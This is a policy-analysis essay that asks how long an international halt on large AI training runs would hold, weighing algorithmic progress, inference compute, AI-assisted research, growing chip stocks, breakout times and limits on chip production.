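In the formula, an improvement helps a small training run as much as a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by retraining older designs. They compared a modern transformer with an early one and with an LSTM, the kind of network researchers commonly used for language before 2017. All the models were tiny, with at most 29 million weights.

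Most algorithmic improvements since 2017 were modest. Each one tested saved less than half the compute, all of them together saved less than a factor of ten, and the savings were about the same at every scale. The change from the LSTM to the transformer saved more at larger scales. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, its advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute.

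Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it comes from two changes that help large runs more: the transformer, and the better balance between model size and the amount of training text that developers adopted after 2022. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a few chips can perform in a few minutes, the gain over the same eleven years is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

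A hidden project running 16 H100s for a year would have enough compute to benefit substantially from better algorithms. It would have about 15 times the 2023 budget for which the extended curves give gains of 2.1 times a year. At that rate, the wait in the first column of the table would be 10.5 years, compared with 7.1 at the older estimate of 3 times a year. The wait would stretch to 29 years only if the project's future gains resembled those at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If nobody found another improvement whose benefit grows with scale, leaving only the small general ones (a factor of 2.6 in eleven years), it would be about 90 years.

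The long waits deserve some weight because the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger transformers, all built with the same methods, can appear to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with a standard transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage. A hidden project would start from today's methods, so it would gain nothing from progress that appears only in comparison with the methods of 2012.

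Their result is fragile, however, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the curves extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. If the difference between the two slopes is off by a quarter, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. The headline number has also changed between versions of the paper. Epoch AI's newsletter discusses a gain of more than 20,000 times at a somewhat larger budget, and Tadepalli quotes 6,930. The experiments don't cover better data, post-training, or methods developed after 2023.

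*Algorithmic progress in language models* had already looked for gains that grow with scale and found almost none, so its main model left them out. That analysis used published results from many developers, in which better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. A controlled experiment can separate them better, but this one covers only tiny models. Neither study settles whether the gains are larger for a training run of 10²³ FLOP.

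One comparison uses training runs of about the relevant size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took roughly as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, about 3×10²³ FLOP, and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year from this and similar models. OpenAI may have distilled gpt-oss-20b from a larger model, in which case new training algorithms explain less of the gain. But a hidden project could also train on a larger model's answers, so the comparison is still fair for judging a limit on training compute.

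*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A reaches T, better algorithms help only if the developer also adds compute, so a cap on compute would hold indefinitely. The paper accepts that past improvements favoured large runs, but suggests that this may be because developers were expanding their compute and wanted methods that worked well at larger scales. Under a cap, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

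So scale-dependence casts the most doubt on the slow rows of the table. They describe gains from training methods in general, and a wait of 7 years could easily become 10 or more. The catch-up rows are less affected, since they come from models that people trained with less compute, often using distillation and better data. For a team with 16 chips that only wants to match a known model, a wait of about 3 to 10 years fits most of the evidence. That is a wide range for anyone deciding how long a compute limit can work without other restrictions.

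The same experiments strengthen MIRI's argument about sudden gains. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets, which equals four years of progress at a threefold yearly rate, while MIRI counts two years. They also say that the 2024 study attributes a 60-fold gain to the transformer, although MIRI takes its figure of 7.2 from that same study. Either way, a large part of a decade's progress came from one design, and an average rate is little help in predicting when the next such design will arrive.

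### Using more compute after training

A developer can also improve a trained model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can produce many answers and a program can pick the best. Neither method involves training, so a limit on training FLOP doesn't apply.

Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and a former US executive order attach no obligations to inference. He suggests, as an illustration and without measurements, that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers at once might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses much more compute on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and another Epoch AI researcher judged the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to be equivalent to about a tenfold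 increase in pre-training compute. The move also made models considerably more expensive to run.

Tadepalli cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute to train it. If the trade also works in reverse, a project with a hundredth of the training compute would need ten to a hundred times as much compute for each answer. There is probably a limit to how far extra computing at this stage can make up for less training, because a weak enough model won't find the right answer however many times it tries.

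For the project with 16 chips, a tenfold substitution of inference for training compute would shorten the wait by 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, or by 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. This saving would have to come from new ways of using inference, because Grok 4 is a reasoning model and its scores already include the gain from reasoning.

The compute needed for each answer matters more for some dangers than for others. If a model could help someone design a biological weapon, that person would need relatively few answers, and using a hundred times the usual compute for each might be no obstacle. A project that wanted thousands of copies to do AI research around the clock would need far more answers than 16 chips could supply. Inference is therefore a poor substitute for training when the aim is to automate work on a large scale, unless the project also has many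 chips.

The MIRI drafts don't restrict prompting and similar techniques, so governments and companies with large numbers of chips could lawfully use far more inference compute on an existing model to get better results from it. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that the agreement may depend too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute to improve, and mentions OpenAI's first reasoning models as an early sign of change. It says the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but that this is less certain if they adopted it later.

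## Whether algorithmic progress would continue during a halt

The waits calculated above assume that researchers keep improving their methods at the pace of recent years. That pace came while almost all their resources were growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, the stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, and the compute in training runs four- to fivefold. A halt would stop training runs from growing, and research budgets might stop growing too.

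In most industries ideas get harder to find, so steady progress takes more and more effort. Economists often describe this with an equation for the speed of improvement:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and R is research effort, which combines staff, experiments and the work of AI systems. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, very roughly, that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which requires λ and β to be equal. If effort then changes once, to m times its present level, and stays there, the gain in efficiency after t years is

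A = (1 + λ m^λ t ln 3)^(1/λ)

| Research effort once the halt begins | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 243-fold | 59,000-fold |
| Rises fourfold, then stays constant | 23- to 42-fold | 45- to 144-fold |
| Stays at its present level | 6- to 14-fold | 12- to 42-fold |
| Falls by nine-tenths, then stays constant | 1.5- to 3.5-fold | 2- to 7-fold |

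The lower figures apply if doubling the effort doubles the speed of discovery (λ = 1), and the higher ones if it adds 41 per cent (λ = 0.5). The results are sensitive to the starting rate. If efficiency has really been growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, constant effort would still produce a gain of 50- to 250-fold in five years. The equation also describes smooth progress, so it doesn't account for another discovery like the transformer. But it does suggest that holding research effort constant, without reducing it, would slow progress a lot.

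### Reasons to expect a slowdown

A halt could seriously slow algorithmic progress because researchers could no longer test new methods in large training runs. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and much of the measured progress since 2012 came from changes that help large runs most.

The lack of large tests would matter less for a secret project, though. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, everyone else could still test methods at the scale a project with 16 H100s could reach in a year. A company with 100,000 H100s could do about 17 such runs a day. The lack of large tests would mainly hamper a government that openly left the halt and tried to use all its chips at once, because nobody would have tried its methods at that scale.

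A halt would also reduce funding for research. AI companies pay for much of their research with outside investment, which investors provide because they expect better models, and a halt would remove that prospect for as long as it lasted. Some funding would probably continue, because companies selling equally capable models would compete on price and want cheaper inference. Some methods that make inference cheaper, such as using 8-bit numbers, also make training cheaper. Investors who expected the halt to end soon might also fund research in preparation. I know of no way to put a percentage on these effects.

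Followers also depend on the leaders' work for some of their progress. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese AI companies are 6 to 7 months behind the American leaders and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the think tank expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that training on American models' answers reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch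 AI finds between release dates.

ChinaTalk estimates the benefit of following at slightly more than 6.5 months, because followers can also buy training data later and more cheaply, hear which techniques worked, and sometimes steal secrets. The gap between American companies and their followers may also be larger than it appears, since American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

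These figures don't apply directly to a halt. A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months only if effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year, and most of that growth comes from larger training runs. If compute were frozen and methods improved threefold a year, a 16-fold shortfall would take two and a half years to make up.

The estimate does cast doubt on the fastest catch-up rates, of 16- and 60-fold a year, which researchers measured while stronger models to learn from were appearing every few months. Under a halt, a secret project could still train on the answers of existing models, but it could benefit from this only once. But followers also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations that one study traced in its V3 model, although that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work.

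### How much computing research needs

That study is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published unusually full accounts of their methods. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

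The compute totals are small. All the experiments in the transformer paper took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips of the time. A single H100 could repeat them in about 11 hours at the speed the MIRI drafts assume. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

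Barnett then checked how many of the papers would have fitted under various compute caps. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s per research team. The MIRI drafts' ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped none, since the paper that used the most compute needed 3.85×10²³ FLOP across all its experiments. Twenty-four of the 36 papers each used less than 10²² FLOP in total, the level at which the drafts begin to require notice or approval.

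These totals are probably too low, because they leave out unpublished failed experiments, most of the later work of checking that a method still helps in larger models, post-training, and whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret. Half the innovations also may not account for half the progress. Of the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most important, the transformer would have fit easily under the GPT-2 cap, but the experiments that established the better balance between model size and training text took about 10²³ FLOP and would have exceeded it.

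On the other hand, these researchers had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could use smaller models and stop unpromising experiments sooner. Barnett finds that compute per innovation has grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, excluding innovations that need almost no compute, and he thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress. But the trend reflects how much compute researchers used when they had plenty, so it may be a poor guide to how much they would need.

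A halt on large training runs would also leave most research computing in place. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the rest. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI moved its strongest model, Astra, into more secure research environments because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, and about 85 per cent of the freed computing went to other models.

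This evidence covers one week at one company, which expected to return to Astra. The figures also measure only computing use, and researchers may have learned less from the substitute experiments. Still, the episode suggests that researchers who lose access to large runs will quickly find other uses for the chips.

### Replacing experiments with researchers

If a halt made computing scarce, researchers might compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily research labour can replace computing. When σ is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing. When σ is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back progress however much labour is available. When σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

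Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. Their baseline equation asks how far companies responded by using more computing per employee:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, based on research compute, the number of employees, wages and the price of compute. This suggests that the two are good substitutes.

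Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the company's largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

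The two versions disagree because a unit of computing became cheaper, while the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If one counts operations, they seem to have switched to the cheaper input, but if one counts experiments, they seem to have been forced to pay for the more expensive one.

The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is nine times training compute. The size of this ratio doesn't affect σ if it is constant. But a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second version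 is meant to measure the effect of that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which puts it just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

Replies in 2026 have not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests randomly varying the labour and compute that research teams get or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress but leaves this out of his model.

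The disagreement matters less for a halt than it seems to. The second version gives a pessimistic result because the largest models kept growing, so each experiment needed more compute. Under a halt they would stop growing, and additional research chips would allow more experiments of the relevant size. Even a low σ would probably not be much of an obstacle to improving methods for small training runs until AI systems had multiplied research labour many times over.

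### Existing models as researchers

A halt that permits inference also permits existing models to work on better algorithms. Anthropic rates the work in its own research and development from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" (AL4) means the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks over many steps, were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform.

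OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their own work, and neither company measured discoveries. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 shows how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%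 of its own code*.

Estimates of the effect on productivity are even less reliable. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's researchers reported about 4 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers the higher figure very likely an overestimate, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. A fourfold rise in research effort is therefore a high estimate of what today's models add.

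People worry about AI systems that do AI research mainly because each generation could help build a better one, which would then do still better research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that, for this loop to speed up without additional staff or computing, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Even Anthropic's fourfold figure, spread over the 16 points that its models gained in the same period, comes to only 9 per cent per point. According to the paper, the inputs are very uncertain and the effect has been growing.

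A halt interrupts this loop because researchers can't lawfully use their discoveries to build a more capable model. Under a fixed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the interruption could be temporary. Developers could keep training better models below the limit, but they would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency to match Grok 4. Until then, the new models would be less useful for research than existing ones. If governments lowered the threshold as methods improved, the loop would stay interrupted for everyone who complied.

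A smaller loop would remain, because existing models could find ways to run existing models with less compute, and the same chips could then run more copies to look for further savings. METR tested how much extra spending on agents helps by having them speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human enthusiasts also compete. The agents found improvements at low cost at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that running ever more copies of today's models would be a poor substitute for better models or more people.

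Existing models might help a secret project most with ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the test's range fifteen months later. A small team without experts could have a model reproduce published methods.

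### The rate to expect

If research stayed legal and kept roughly its present staff and chips, the equation gives an average gain of 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year over the first five years, or about 2-fold if existing models quadrupled research effort. These figures assume a past rate of threefold a year. If that rate was tenfold, as Epoch AI guesses, constant effort gives 2- to 3-fold. It is therefore reasonable to expect gains of 1.5- to 3-fold a year early in a halt, with the rate declining afterwards. A project that aims only to match an existing model could make faster gains at the start.

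A ban on research would lower these rates only to the extent that it reduced research effort. Starting from the threefold rate, if a ban removed nine-tenths of that effort, efficiency would grow by about 1.1- to 1.3-fold a year over the first five years.

The larger uncertainty is whether research effort would stay constant while factories kept making chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest of the research budget went to computing, and the amount of computing kept tripling every year while staff numbers stayed the same, methods would keep improving about twofold a year without slowing.

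## What growing chip stocks do to a halt

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run the MIRI drafts allow, in under three minutes. A halt that covers only training would let that stock keep growing.

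### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its count on company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates. Most of its uncertainty ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two, and the total still includes chips that their owners have retired.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled during 2025. It also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

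If the stock tripled to 15 million H100-equivalents in 2025, buyers added about 10 million that year. Buying 2.5 times as many in 2026 would add another 25 million and bring the stock to around 40 million by the end of the year. This extrapolation could easily be off by a third.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chip designer Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that share could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if China can't get foreign memory chips.

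Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's computing power, which implies a national total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and outside analysts still can't estimate within a factor of five how many have reached China anyway. This uncertainty suggests a halt would be hard to verify. Inspectors who asked every country to declare its chips would have to check the answers against records of about this quality. If they missed 1 per cent of a stock of 40 million, they would miss 400,000 chips.

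Old chips won't leave the stock quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that developers typically publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across designs. The Institute for Progress found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022. Both findings concern when developers switch to better chips, which they usually do before the old ones break. If a halt kept better chips off the market, owners would have less reason to replace the ones they have.

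### Working out a breakout time

A country that openly abandons a halt has a breakout time of roughly

breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's full speed that training actually achieves. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a million of them at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3.5×10²⁵ a day. They would take about 15 days to reach 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run and the largest that Epoch AI lists. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take them about 290 days. Ten times as many chips would cut each time tenfold.

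| H100-equivalents | Comparable stock | Time for 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | The largest data centre in late 2024 | 5 months | 8 years |
| 1 million | | 15 days | 290 days |
| 2 million | China, end of 2025 | 7 days | 5 months |
| 10 million | United States, end of 2025 | 35 hours | 29 days |
| 40 million | World, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 9 hours | 7 days |

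The last column is more useful, because a country that already has models as good as Grok 4 is unlikely to leave a halt just to train another one. But 10²⁸ is only an illustration. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous system.

Some of these times may be overestimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, about double the speed assumed here. If a developer could do the whole run with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, a million chips would need about 7 days for the smaller run and 146 days for the larger.

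The reasons to think the times are too short are stronger. The formula covers only the final run, and final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A government that also had to do the experiments might need ten times as long. It would also have to combine many sites, because even the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, which recently held the record for a single site, has only about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Results travel more slowly between sites than between chips in the same building, which lowers utilisation.

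### The model of the Iran nuclear deal

Breakout time is a term from nuclear arms control for the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges, its uranium stock and its level of enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. The negotiators chose the limits to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond.

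In September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met, a proposal for an AI pause borrowed this design. It would set the limit lower than most proposals, which set it at the point where models become dangerous. From the lower limit, a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities, which the proposal defines as AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. The extra margin is there because each model helps researchers build the next, so progress is fastest just before models become dangerous. Even a harmless model could therefore leave too little time to catch someone who kept developing AI.

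The target is two to three years because nobody can estimate breakout time well. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, there would still be about a year to act.

The pausing authority could lengthen breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by reducing the number of chips anyone may hold. A pause with GPT-6 as the strongest permitted model might be about as safe as one with a weaker model and twice the chips (the ratio is illustrative). If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could order the deletion of the strongest permitted model. If someone released the weights of a forbidden model, it could lower the limit on chips.

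The proposal overstates the difference between AI and uranium when it argues that a stock of enriched uranium doesn't speed up the enrichment of more. Enriching uranium to a few per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is why the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent as well as limiting quantity. The nuclear case therefore supports setting a limit well below the danger level.

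The numbers are harder to accept. The proposal's author thinks that, at the current pace, AI is one to two years from full self-improvement, and that the best models with public weights are six to eight months behind the leading private ones. Deleting the private models would therefore gain eight months at most, because nobody can recall the public ones. On those estimates, breakout time would be somewhere between a year and a half and a little under three years. Much of the target range would be out of reach without also cutting the number of chips. (A single violator would probably be slower than the whole industry is now, which helps.)

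The 2015 nuclear agreement limited only Iran's breakout time, while the countries on the other side kept their own arsenals. In an AI halt, the United States and China would both have to accept limits, and each would inspect the other. At their present shares of chips, the United States would have to give up about six of every seven of its chips to have the same breakout time as China.

### Watching the chips or dismantling them

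MIRI's drafters chose inspections over dismantling the chip industry, although they accept that this could cut breakout time from a decade or more to very little. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would reduce the need for inspections.

Monitoring works well against a secret project in a declared data centre, but much less well against a government that expels the inspectors and keeps the chips. With 10 million chips, that government could finish a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in a month. Economic sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly, so other countries would have to rely on the sabotage and military strikes that the drafts permit as a last resort. Large data centres are easy targets, but a threat to bomb one in the United States or China is much less credible than a threat to bomb one in a small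 country.

Governments could also keep some of the chips. At its present share, the United States would hold about 29 million of a world stock of 40 million. It would have to give up 99 per cent of them to make a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP take 2.7 years, which is within the range the September proposal asks for. The remaining 290,000 would be about a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, far too few to keep existing services running for everyone. If the country also had to do ten times as much computing in experiments, it could keep 10 per cent of its chips and have the same breakout time.

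This trade-off gets worse every year that production continues, because each new chip has to be dismantled, monitored or tolerated. The drafters list the spread of hardware as one reason an agreement would become harder to verify the longer governments wait.

### The compute overhang objection

In 2023, critics of a pause cited hardware growth as a reason not to pause at all. Most pause proposals at the time did not cover chip research, which is politically difficult to stop because graphics chips have so many other uses. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years since 2006. At that rate, it would be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause and 256 times as great after a twenty-year pause, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

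The critics considered such a jump dangerous because developers make AI systems safer by trial and error. They find the flaws in one model before they build a somewhat stronger one, and a large jump skips the models in between. The critics also pointed out that existing models would keep getting stronger during a pause, since cheaper chips let a model compute for longer on each question.

Their trend has held, and Epoch AI still finds that computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. But that is an increase of only 1.3 times a year, while the world's chip stock tripled in 2025. Most of the recent growth comes from companies spending more, so the size of an overhang depends mainly on whether they would keep spending during a halt.

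**Demand might fall.** A halt would remove one of the main reasons to buy chips, training stronger models, but companies would still need chips to run existing models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most large AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get, so some buyers would probably take the chips that others no longer wanted.

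The next table starts from the extrapolated 40 million chips and an output of 25 million in 2026, and assumes no chips wear out. The last column gives the breakout time of a country with a tenth of the world's chips, which is about China's share.

| Chip production during the halt | World stock after 5 years | World stock after 10 years | Time for 10²⁸ FLOP with a tenth of the stock, after 10 years |
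|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the 2026 level | 165 million | 290 million | 10 days |
| Falls by three-quarters | 71 million | 103 million | 28 days |
| Stops | 40 million | 40 million | 72 days |

If production instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach about 4 billion H100 equivalents after five years. Even with more efficient chips, it would need several hundred gigawatts of electricity, compared with just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Growth on that scale is therefore unlikely with or without a halt. If production stayed constant and chips failed after six years, the stock would level off at about 150 million.

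A fall in demand would therefore make the overhang much smaller, but production would have to fall very far before the stock stopped growing.

A limit on production would stop the growth directly, which makes it the most complete reply to the critics, but it would not remove the existing overhang. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform about 6×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if the company used them for nothing else, twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4. Companies need their chips for customers and experiments, so they don't do this now. After a long halt, with rivals starting at the same moment, they might give up those uses.

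**Training could resume gradually.** For example, an authority could raise the limit tenfold each year and test the new models before each increase. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP would then take four steps, however many chips had accumulated. The critics doubted that any government would keep to such a schedule. They expected the end of a pause to become a bitter political issue, with the limits lifted quickly or haphazardly.

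Gradual resumption is a good way to avoid a sudden jump if the halt ends by agreement. If it ends because a country walks out, the critics are right, because nobody will follow the schedule and the number of chips will determine how large the next models can be. Limiting chip production helps in both cases, because the chips that make a sudden jump possible also shorten breakout time.

A jump also has to be compared with what would happen without a halt, when developers would use the same chips sooner. A halt removes the chance to learn from the models in between, but it gives safety researchers more time. The critics thought that time would be worth little, because researchers would have no models stronger than GPT-4 to study. That was a serious objection in 2023, but a halt that began now would leave researchers with much stronger models.

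### Better chips in ordinary computers

Even if inspectors watched every data centre, a halt would still depend on what chips people can buy. The 16 H100s that the MIRI drafts allow outside declared facilities cost about $500,000 in 2025. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years, the same computing power will cost about $31,000 after ten years and $2,000 after twenty. Its electricity use will also be harder to spot. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the rate Epoch AI finds, chips with the same total speed will draw less than one kilowatt after a decade, about as much as a microwave oven.

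These trends describe AI chips, and gaming chips may not follow them exactly. Gaming chips have less memory and slower connections, so large groups of them are bad at training large models. The MIRI drafts would restrict research into training on consumer hardware to preserve that obstacle. But data-centre GPUs were developed from graphics chips, and advances in manufacturing can benefit both, so a production limit that covered only data-centre chips would let consumer chips keep improving.

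Improving hardware, on its own, is a slow threat to a halt. Someone training for a year on 16 H100s would have about 1/2,500 of the computing used for Grok 4, and cheaper hardware would take 28 years to close that gap on the same $500,000 budget. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, better hardware would shorten the wait only from 7.1 years to 5.7. But if a research ban held algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, better hardware would shorten the wait from 43 years to 17.

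## Proposals to limit AI chip production

Better and cheaper hardware can shorten a halt by decades even when a research ban holds, and a growing stock of chips shortens breakout time. A limit on chip production would slow both trends. Some proposals would only track new chips, while others would stop factories from making AI chips or companies from building data centres to house them. The most detailed plan, from October 2026, would switch the factories to making chips that can run AI models but can't practically train them. All of these plans rely on the fact that only a few companies can make advanced chips.

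### The supply chain

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine is about the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In Mint, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, three of the researchers behind the October plan, write that delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss.

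Governments could therefore control the supply of new machines by inspecting or stopping one company. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran nuclear deal, points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. A country that wanted to build its own machines would first have to develop advanced optics and lasers, and inspectors could also monitor the suppliers and specialists needed for that work.

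A ban on new chipmaking machines would take years to have much effect, though, because chipmakers can keep using the ones they own. To cut output quickly, governments would have to act at the factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and its main rivals are Samsung and Intel. These factories also make processors for phones and laptops. The book's supplement suggests that this work could continue while inspectors check that none of the output is specialised for AI.

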